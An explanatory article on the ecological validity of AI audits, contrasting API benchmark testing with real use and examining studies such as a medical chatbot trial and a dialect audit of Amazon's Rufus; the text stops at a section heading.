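# Ecological validity of AI audits: how test conditions differ from real use

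## What an AI audit is and what ecological validity means

An AI audit assesses an AI system against stated expectations so that someone can hold its makers or operators to account. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the real setting that the tester wants to describe. Auditors of chatbots have reason to worry about it. Many of them write or borrow a set of prompts, send these one at a time to a model through its API (the programming interface that software uses to access the model) and score the replies, with no user involved. Ordinary users mostly use the same model in an app or on a website, writing in their own words, over several turns and for their own purposes. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

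### From landlords to language models

Audits of this kind began as tests of people. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces them to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, Emily or Lakisha, and compare the responses. In other audits, hired testers apply for a mortgage or try to buy a car in person. These are field experiments. Employers treat the résumés as real applications, and the design works only if they do not know they are being tested.

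Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing the same to the algorithms of internet platforms. They argued that researchers need many systematic queries, because a platform may give each user different output and a single user's trial and error would show little. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, with little interest in any particular one, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually concerns one named platform. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes the resulting method as a black-box assessment. The auditor, who cannot see inside the system, queries it repeatedly with varied inputs and checks whether it works worse for some groups of people. Researchers have since applied the method to chatbots and the models behind them, but these audits have lost much of the realistic setting.

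Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more strictly than everyday usage does. The assessors must work apart from the team that built the system, though they may belong to the same company. They must examine a specific, identifiable system, ideally one in use. A widely used open-source model or program can stand in for a commercial product. For example, auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio examined OpenCV, the software underneath it. Auditors must also compare the system with an expectation, which can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold, and the comparison must inform a judgement with consequences. This definition excludes many academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the audit's target and external otherwise. External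 auditors usually struggle to get the information they need.

Ecological validity is pressing for audits because they are required to have consequences. A leaderboard can rank models on an artificial task and do little harm, but an auditor wants to justify a decision about a deployed system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office fining TikTok for improper use of children's data. It also repeats a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use an audit to appear accountable without being so. An audit under conditions that never occur in real use would suit that purpose well, whatever the auditor intended.

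Audits also differ in what they examine. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes a model. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model. Mökander and colleagues recommend all three, with the output of each used in the others, partly because the same model can be used in a spell-checker and in a diagnostic tool. It is a mistake to treat the result of a model audit as a finding about an application.

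### One audit, from prompts to score

The audit by Wang and colleagues shows the usual procedure. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). One of these, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Wang and colleagues drew 200 of its questions at random and sent each to every model five times, always in a new session with no earlier conversation. A program then found the chosen answer in each reply by simple pattern matching, or with a small language model if that failed, and compared it with the answer key.

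The score is accuracy, the share of correct replies across 200 questions, each asked in five runs, for a total of 1,000 replies per model. Wang and colleagues also computed how often two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong. To check the automatic scoring across all nine benchmarks, they reviewed 1,280 items by hand, most of which the program had marked wrong, and agreed with the program on 98.7 per cent.

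Most auditors would stop after careful API testing like this, but Wang and colleagues also sent the same prompts through the public chat websites to see whether the API scores carry over. The API score alone describes how a model with no memory of any user answers 200 questions that did not come from users.

### Two meanings of ecological validity

Ecological validity has two definitions. The older one comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that he meant a correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of the world that the cue indicates. This definition has nothing to do with whether experiments are realistic. *Psychology's Scientific Revolution* (Hammond, 1978) gives the height of a person's forehead and the size of their vocabulary as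 two cues to intelligence. Each cue has its own ecological validity, which researchers can compute without asking anyone to make a judgment.

Suppose that across a town's shops the skin colour of avocados correlates 0.7 with their ripeness. In Brunswik's sense, 0.7 is the ecological validity of colour as a cue to ripeness, and it doesn't depend on any experiment. In today's sense, ecological validity is a property of an experiment. If a psychologist shows shoppers photographs of avocados on a screen and counts how often they pick a ripe one, the experiment's ecological validity is how well its results generalise to the shop, where shoppers can squeeze the fruit. The results may not generalise, even though colour still correlates 0.7 with ripeness.

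Brunswik used a different term, representative design, for designing experiments so that their results apply outside the laboratory. He argued that researchers should sample situations for the same reason they sample people, so that they can generalise to others. The variables in an experiment should have the same ranges, distributions and correlations as in the setting of interest. Hammond complained that psychologists kept sampling people but not situations. In a 1977 study, 118 participants rated a single person, and a 1978 study of lying had only one liar. Chatbot auditors can make the same mistake. If they collect a thousand replies to one writer's prompts, they learn a good deal about the model's randomness but very little about the variety of things people ask.

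Hammond dated the change of meaning to 1974, after which prominent psychologists, including Urie Bronfenbrenner and Ulric Neisser, began to write about the ecological validity of experiments, results or theories. However, his own list includes Martin Orne, who did so in 1970. Hammond thought it was bad science to redefine an established technical term without mentioning its earlier use, and that psychologists would be left to reinvent the ideas they had muddled. His *Representative Design* (1998) was still explaining the rule that limits how far researchers may generalise from the circumstances they have observed.

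Kihlstrom defends both uses in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* (2021), arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. In the avocado example, if the psychologist chose photographs in which colour no longer indicated ripeness, shoppers who sensibly rely on colour would do badly on the screen even though they do well in the shop.

Hammond has lost the argument over what "ecological validity" means. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science opens with the modern sense, and AI researchers use only that one. But part of his complaint still holds. "The real world" has no stated properties, so a critic can call any experiment unrealistic without saying what is missing. Holleman and colleagues find the same problem in a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry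 cats in boxes that they could open with a latch, and Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying a concrete fault in them. An AI company can give the same reply to critics who say only that a benchmark is unrealistic.

### Content, task and context

One way to make ecological validity concrete is to identify where a test differs from real use. In 2001 the psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed judging ecological validity on at least three dimensions, which Holleman and colleagues list as the nature of the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. Wang and colleagues translate these for language models into the content that goes into the model, the task it performs, and the context of the interaction.

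In a chatbot audit, the content is the prompts. Harvey and colleagues criticize earlier audits of dialect bias for giving models tweets, which people had written for other readers and purposes. In one of those audits, the task was to associate a tweet's author with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences, which few users ask a chatbot to do. Harvey and colleagues instead put questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and measured the quality of the answers. They queried the product itself, so the context was also close to real use. The content was less realistic because they generated the dialect prompts from features that linguists have documented, instead of using prompts written by real customers.

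Context is whatever surrounds the prompt, including the chat interface or API, the hidden instructions a company places before the user's message, stored memories, search tools and earlier turns. Wang and colleagues think researchers have made good progress on realistic content and tasks but have given context less attention.

Whether a context is realistic depends on whose use is being studied. A bare API is an unrealistic setting for studying teenagers asking for advice, but it is the normal setting for a firm whose software sends invoices to a model for sorting. There is also no agreed way to combine the three dimensions into one score. Holleman and colleagues doubt that researchers can place an experiment on a scale from artificial to natural without first specifying the situation they mean.

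### How it differs from other kinds of validity

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats African American English (AAE) worse than Standard American English (SAE). The dataset behind one earlier audit paired AAE tweets with versions that crowdworkers had rewritten in SAE. Harvey and colleagues found that the crowdworkers had also made the text more formal and removed swearing. In more than a tenth of the pairs they checked for common swear words, the original contained more of them than the rewritten version.

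This weakens construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after, because the pairs capture formality and profanity as well as dialect. (Harvey and colleagues use the closely related term "substantive validity".) The same flaw also weakens internal validity, the degree to which a study shows that its supposed cause produced its result. Rude prompts tend to draw rude replies, so the swearing could explain a difference that the auditor attributes to dialect.

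If the auditor repairs the pairs, external validity concerns whether the finding holds for other dialects, other models or next year's version, while ecological validity concerns whether it holds for speakers of African American English who type their own questions into a product. These two kinds of validity overlap heavily. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004) find the difference so small that they doubt psychology needed the term "ecological validity". The term is still useful to auditors because it refers to the setting their readers care about.

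### Looking like use and predicting use

People who call a test ecologically valid may mean either that it resembles real use or that its results hold in real use. Kvavilashvili and Ellis call these properties representativeness and generalizability, and give examples of each without the other.

Some artificial tests of memory have generalised very well. In 1897 Adolf Jost had people learn lists of nonsense syllables with 24 repetitions. They recalled three times as much when they spread the repetitions over twelve days as when they did them all in three. Nobody learns nonsense syllables in daily life, yet later researchers found broadly the same advantage for spelling lists and multiplication facts in classrooms, and for postal workers learning to type postcodes. Other researchers used a more natural test, asking people to remember to make a phone call or post a card at a set time during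 their ordinary lives. The results were a poor guide to memory because the researchers could not control who used a written reminder, or who remembered and did not bother.

An auditor can judge whether a test resembles real use by reading the prompts and inspecting the set-up. To find out whether the test predicts what happens in real use, the auditor also needs a second measurement, taken in use or close to it, to compare with the test result. Clinical neuropsychologists have used this stricter meaning of ecological validity for some time. Holleman and colleagues quote a definition from that field under which a test of cognitive function is ecologically valid to the degree that it predicts a patient's impairment in everyday life. This meaning is also better for audits, because a regulator or a hospital acts on the prediction. Realistic prompts may make a good prediction more likely, but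 auditors still need the comparison to establish it. Researchers have made this comparison directly for medical chatbots by testing them alone and then with people.

### The case against testing models in isolation

Mökander and colleagues argue that it is difficult to assess an AI system's risks independently of the context in which it is deployed. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) summarizes earlier critical work arguing that evaluating a model apart from the system around it is incomplete, and that a benchmark score may not predict how that system behaves. Harvey and colleagues and Wang and colleagues apply this general criticism to chatbots.

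In the strongest version of the critics' argument, the outcome in use depends on the model m, the product p around it, the user u and the history h of their earlier exchanges, so it can be written as f(m, p, u, h). A standard test measures f(m, p₀, u₀, h₀), where p₀ is a bare API, u₀ means there is no real user and h₀ is an empty history. The critics claim that these factors interact. One model's performance may fall more than another's when a confused user describes a problem badly, or when a conversation reaches its fiftieth turn, and then no fixed correction can turn the test score into a forecast. The difference between test and use would do little harm if product, user and history shifted every model's result by the same amount, because the auditor could measure the shift once and subtract it, and the ranking of models would stay the same.

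The criticism therefore depends on measurable facts about f. An artificial feature that does not interact with anything is harmless, which is one reason some psychologists have resisted the demand for realistic methods. On the product term, the evidence from Wang and colleagues supports the critics. The gap between API and chat interface varied substantially across systems and benchmarks, and they could not reliably eliminate it by adjusting the settings that the API exposes.

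## Medical chatbots tested alone and with people: the gap measured and divided

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same medical scenarios to three language models alone and to people using them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent.

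### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and revised each until all three agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so that participants had to decide what to mention.

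Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants imagined having the symptoms in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Most did this for two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

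To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario with the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

| Bean and colleagues' results | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
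| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care. About 43 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 20 per cent expected from random guessing. The 61-point drop shows that testing the models alone poorly predicted how well people would do with them. For a health service deciding whether to offer such a chatbot, the comparison with the control group matters more, because it shows that people were no better off with the chatbot than with what they already had.

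The size of the drop also differs greatly between the two questions. Bean and colleagues call the level of care a key measure, because a patient's treatment depends on reaching the right service. On that question, the models alone averaged only 56.3 per cent, about 12 points above the people using them, and for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fairly describes the results for naming conditions, but it is too generous on the level of care, where the models alone were wrong more than four times in ten.

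One model's advantage over another could also disappear when people used them. Tested alone, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 on the level of care, but neither group of users did significantly better than people with no chatbot. This is the kind of interaction between model and user that concerns critics of isolated testing.

### Where the loss occurred

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

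An omitted detail could change the advice. One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks around the brain. Two participants sent messages about it, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues describe the messages as very similar and treat the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model. However, the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that one participant had stressed how suddenly the headache began and the other had not mentioned it. Sudden onset is a warning sign of a haemorrhage, so the model had some reason to answer differently, though a doctor would probably have asked how the headache began.

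*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models usually skip questioning the patient, because a test case begins after someone has put the patient's problem into clear words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

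The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused its response narrowly on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

Even when a model mentioned a correct condition, participants often failed to report it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34 per cent of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately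 withheld information, then used it to check the model's suggestions.

Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions, although the margins of error overlap. An auditor who scored only the transcripts might therefore have picked the model whose users did worst.

Thirty conversations are a small sample, and readers can disagree about what went wrong in any of them. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed twelve conversations from the same trial. One took a model's lack of response for a technical fault, while the other saw hostility. The figures for how often models mentioned a correct condition are more reliable, because Bean and colleagues searched all the conversations, using GPT-4o to extract the condition names.

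### Would exam questions have given a warning?

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the study's scenarios and gave them to the three models, which mostly scored above 60 per cent, the pass mark for humans. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition, and in 26 of them it was also higher than the share who chose the right level of care. In several cases the model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored under 20 per cent on the scenario.

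The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario, and scores from so few questions are too noisy to show a strong correlation. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing participants with simulated patients, but these predicted the human results poorly too.

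Exam results can mislead even when chatbots are tested without users. A team led by Marvin Kopka tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on the cases of 45 real patients. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Kopka concluded that models with near-perfect exam results do not necessarily give patients reliable advice.

### Dividing the 61 points

A benchmark score forecasts performance in use only if certain assumptions hold, for example that users describe their symptoms as a doctor would. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose dividing the evaluation-deployment gap among the assumptions that fail:

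R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ_a Γ_a

Here f is the model, R_D(f) is its performance in deployment, R_B(f) is its performance on the benchmark, and Γ_a is the contribution of assumption a. If every assumption holds, the contributions are all close to zero and the benchmark score is a good forecast of deployment performance.

Raman and colleagues apply the formula to the share of correctly named conditions in the trial by Bean and colleagues. They relax one assumption at a time, which means replacing a feature of the test with the matching feature of use and measuring again. The models alone, with the doctors' text, start at 95 per cent. When Raman and colleagues replace that text with a single message in a participant's own words, accuracy falls to 83 per cent. With the whole conversation in place of the single message it falls to 64 per cent. Participants themselves scored 34 per cent, and Raman and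 colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the fact that the user, and not the model, gives the final answer. With the signs that the formula requires,

34 − 95 = (−12) + (−19) + (−30) = −61.

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions about wording and number of turns "task assumptions". A researcher can test these using only conversations. A task assumption amounts to the hypothesis that P_B = P_D, where P_B is the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark and P_D is the distribution in deployment. A sample of real conversations may be enough to reject this hypothesis.

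Outcome assumptions concern what happens beyond the conversation. One is that the model's answer determines the outcome. In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), Raman and colleagues imagine a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis and a patient who dismisses the diagnosis. A benchmark would still count the diagnosis as a success. Another assumption is that an easily measured substitute tracks the result people care about. Raman and colleagues cite a field trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers thought their notes were better when a language model had helped, but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

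Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and that closing the rest requires experiments with people. Closing the gap here means making the forecast more accurate, which would not make the chatbot more useful. A benchmark built from patients' own words and whole conversations would have reported 64 per cent instead of 95, which is still 30 points too high. Raman and colleagues also propose a form for documenting assumptions and a procedure for testing them in stages.

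### Why the order matters

The three contributions depend on the order in which Raman and colleagues relax the assumptions. Suppose they had started with the number of turns and kept the doctors' wording. A longer conversation can do little harm when the first message contains a complete description, so accuracy might have fallen only from 95 to 90 per cent (the 90 is invented for illustration). Switching to participants' wording would then have lowered it from 90 to 64. In this order the turns account for 5 points and the wording for 26, whereas the published order gives 19 and 12. The sum is 31 points either way, but the larger share shifts from the turns to the wording.

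This happens whenever two factors interact. Incomplete messages do more damage in some kinds of conversation than in others, and the formula has to assign the shared damage to one factor or the other. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula as a rough way to rank assumptions. An assumption that contributes a lot in several orders is probably important.

They also say that the total for the task assumptions does not depend on the order, which is true only if both come before the outcome assumption. One could instead start by showing participants the model's reply to the doctors' full text and asking for their answer. If 85 per cent then named a relevant condition, the user's decision would account for 10 points, and wording and turns for the other 51. People may well find it easier to accept a clear reply to a complete description than to pick something out of a muddled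 conversation. So the claim that benchmarks can address only half the gap also depends on the order.

### Problems with the numbers

Raman and colleagues obtained the 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes anything else that differs between the last two measurements. One such difference is the scoring. A response counts as correct if any condition in it is on the doctors' list, and a model gets credit for a condition it mentions anywhere in the conversation, even as one of several possibilities. A participant who reads three suggestions and writes down the most likely one can be marked wrong without having misunderstood or ignored the advice.

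The 64 per cent is also lower than the rate Bean and colleagues report for any of the three models. Their rates average 68.6 per cent. With that average, the task assumptions account for about 26 points and the user's decision for about 34. The difference is small, but it is a reason to treat 12, 19 and 30 as approximate.

Accuracy falls by 19 points when the conversation gets longer, even though people have more chances to mention a missing symptom, possibly because some participants never asked for a diagnosis. Bean and colleagues found several who mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limit what a model is likely to say. If so, part of the 19-point fall comes from what people asked rather than the number of turns.

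The 12 points for wording could reflect either the way patients write or the facts they leave out. Evidence from newer models suggests that missing facts matter more. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 medical cases in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, recommended an acceptable level of care for 81.8 per cent of the original structured prompts and 78.7 per cent of the rewrites, a loss of only three points. Recommending a level of care is a different task from naming a condition, so this result does not settle what caused the 12 points.

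Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that the score of a model tested alone can depend on the form of its answer. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies, but never chose the emergency option when it had to pick a letter from A to D. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, they asked them to choose the level of care from a list, whereas participants read ordinary prose. Some of the difference between models and people on that question may come from the format.

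The 34 per cent comes from an experiment, although Raman and colleagues call it "deployment". Participants, none of them ill, received £2.25 to act out a written scenario in a research chat window that sent their messages to the models' APIs. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. It is hard to know which way that biases the result. A real patient has more reason to take care and can answer questions that the scenario does not cover, but has to describe their symptoms without the written description that participants were given.

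At least some of the behaviour in the trial also occurs in real use. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations from large chatbot datasets and found that people also left out context and asked leading questions. This makes it less likely that participants in the trial wrote incomplete messages only because they were acting. The study cannot confirm the 34 per cent figure, because the conversations do not show what was wrong with the patients or what they did next.

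### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks. But the models alone could improve by only five points at naming conditions in these scenarios, so the gap can narrow only if people name conditions more accurately when they talk with the models. Later trials have measured parts of this, but they do not show whether the 61-point gap has narrowed.

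The largest of these studies examines the first half of the problem, getting the right information to the model. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One chatbot let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either by asking standard medical-history questions or by choosing their own questions over a set number of turns. On average, these four were 27.6 per cent more accurate than the first. The right diagnosis was among the top five suggestions in 77.5 per cent of cases with the standard questions and 72.1 per cent when the chatbot chose its own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

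These percentages cannot be compared with the 34.5 per cent in the earlier trial because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's conclusion. They also treated the diagnosis that participants said a clinician had given them as the correct answer, and only 1,228 people reported one. Still, the comparison between the five chatbots was randomised and the symptoms were real, so it is good evidence that a product can recover some of the lost accuracy by interviewing its users. The user-led chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the study provides little evidence of what a current model would achieve without such an interview.

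Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the trial by Bean and colleagues largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, but that explains only part of it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, yet only about half as many participants named one at the end. Better questioning by the chatbot would not by itself make people act on its answer.

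The most useful evidence on that second half comes from a randomised trial that measured people's decisions before and after they used a tool. Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found that 54.8 per cent of lay people's decisions about where to seek care were right before they used a language model and 54.2 per cent afterwards. With a high-performing symptom checker, an app made for this purpose, the share rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. So software can help people make better decisions, and their failure to benefit from a chatbot is not simply due to ignoring advice.

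More recent trials do not always measure decisions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with two agents that guide people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. To conclude that they also had better appointments requires an outcome assumption of the kind that Raman and colleagues describe.

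Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is closer in design to the trial by Bean and colleagues. It enrolled 6,360 people to assess written cases with either a language model or an ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025. Because it had nearly five times as many participants as the trial by Bean and colleagues, it could detect much smaller differences between people who use chatbots and people who search the web.

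## Test prompts and the prompts people write

An estimated 12 of the 61 points lost in the medical trial came from replacing the doctors' text with patients' own wording. Other systems may show a similar drop between test and real use whenever someone other than a user writes the test prompts. Auditors mostly take prompts from exams, templates, social media or language models, and each source differs from real use in its own way.

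### Where test prompts come from

Exam questions are the most complete test prompts. An examiner has to include every fact a candidate needs to reach the one correct answer, and checks the spelling. Users often do not know which facts matter, may want something that has no single correct answer, and rarely list four possible answers.

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap in it. An auditor might ask a model to write a job reference for Emily, then send the same request for James. Only the name differs, so the auditor can attribute any consistent difference in the replies to the name. But filling one template with a hundred names still tests only one kind of request, and a real user asking for a reference would usually describe the applicant.

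Social media posts contain the slang, mistakes and dialect that exams lack, but they are rarely requests, so the auditor has to invent a task to go with the text.

Language models can write test material in bulk. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, collected 186 job descriptions and had two models write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing some required qualifications and stronger ones by adding qualifications that the employer preferred but did not require. The auditor therefore knows which candidate is better, which real hiring records do not show. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of pairs.

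In the test pairs, one résumé contains everything in the other and more. Real applicants rarely differ so simply, since one may have the degree and another the experience. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for valid screening. A low score is easier to interpret, because a model that cannot rank these pairs is unlikely to handle harder ones.

These departures from real use matter for different reasons. When a user leaves out a fact, a model can get it only by asking, whereas a prompt with misspellings or dialect still contains all the information, and a better model could use it. Purpose matters because it determines what a good answer is. Harvey and colleagues point out that refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping assistant but may be what a school wants from a tutoring chatbot.

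### What the paired tweets measured

Auditors of dialect bias have relied heavily on social media text. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used paired tweets, in African American English and standard English, and found that the models they tested associated the African American English versions with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. Harvey and colleagues found that the standard versions were also more formal and less profane.

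Some of the extra formality came from the instructions to the crowdworkers. The dataset's makers described Standard American English as the language of formal settings. They told the workers to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and write out acronyms, so that "lol" might become "That's funny". They told them to leave all but one swear word unchanged, but many workers deleted others, and some expanded contractions without being asked.

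Let Y(d, f, s) be how negatively a model judges the writer of a tweet in dialect d, with formality f and amount of swearing s. The effect of dialect is

Y(African American, f, s) − Y(Standard, f, s),

with f and s the same on both sides. In the worst pairs, the dataset instead gives

Y(African American, informal, swearing) − Y(Standard, formal, clean).

Harvey and colleagues suggest making f and s more alike on the two sides by comparing the tweets with others that people originally wrote in more standard English, since those would probably be about as informal. They did not repeat the audit with better pairs, so it is unclear how much of the reported bias would remain, though some probably would. They also describe an audit in which Eve Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 existing text in ten varieties of English and had native speakers judge the replies. The speakers found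 more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the minoritized dialects.

### The Rufus audit

For their own audit, Harvey and colleagues wanted prompts that a shopper might send to Rufus. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published, some as suggestions and others as examples of what shoppers had been asking. A program called Multi-VALUE then rewrote each question by inserting grammatical features of a chosen dialect, taken from a database to which 84 linguists contributed. Multi-VALUE inserts obligatory features every time, rare ones 30 per cent of the time, and those in between 60 per cent of the time.

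Each question now had six versions, in Standard American, African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues made each version less formal in three steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. Including the unaltered text, this gave four levels of formality and 720 prompts (30 questions × 6 dialects × 4 levels). Every dialect appears at every level, so readers can separate the effects of dialect from those of formality, which were mixed together in the paired tweets.

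The researchers entered the prompts in Amazon's mobile app by hand and cleared the chat history each time. They marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong or failed to use the relevant text on the product page.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in Standard American English. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Typos made this worse, and prompts that combined typos with a minoritized dialect got the poorest answers. When Harvey and colleagues compared only prompts with typos, however, only Singaporean English had significantly more incorrect answers than Standard American English. Each dialect had 30 such prompts, enough to detect only large differences.

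Omitting the verb "to be" caused many of the failures. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English can leave it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6 per cent of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the verb was missing, Rufus responded to 69 per cent of prompts (25 of 36) by searching for other products instead of answering. Those 36 prompts are variants of at most six questions, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to dismiss. The result also gives Amazon a more specific fault to fix than "dialect bias".

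The results for particular dialects are less reliable. Native speakers had checked Multi-VALUE's output for every dialect in the audit except Singaporean English, the dialect with the worst results. The database lists only 32 features that occur at least rarely in Chicano English, compared with 76 for Appalachian English, and many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals. The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus serves speakers of that dialect well.

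Harvey and colleagues say that their audit can show bias against text written in African American English, but not against Black Americans. Some speakers may switch to more standard English when they type to a machine, and Multi-VALUE changes grammar much more than vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues think it is best to collect prompts from speakers, though external auditors often cannot afford to. They consider a tool based on linguistic data a better substitute than a language model, which tends to exaggerate dialect.

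Entering prompts by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also built an inexpensive copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions found online that may have come from the real product. The copy matched the original more than 90 per cent of the time on whether a response was unsure. This is weaker evidence that the two behave alike if both usually give sure responses. Harvey and colleagues also couldn't test the copy for correctness because it had no access to Amazon's product pages.

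### Tests in other languages

Dialects of English are a mild case because they are at least related to the language that a model trained mostly on English has learned. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of more than 400 audit tools, concludes that even tools built for evaluation often test a single language and do not account for the context of use. On benchmarks developed for the same project in six languages, the performance of language models was fragile across languages. An audit in English therefore cannot support a claim about a product that people use in Swahili or Vietnamese.

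Translating an English test solves only part of this problem. The translated test shows whether a model can handle the language, but it keeps the topics of the original, such as American tax forms, which may not be what speakers of that language ask about. A professional translation also contains none of the spelling mistakes or mixing of languages found in ordinary messages.

### Auditing a system where people use it

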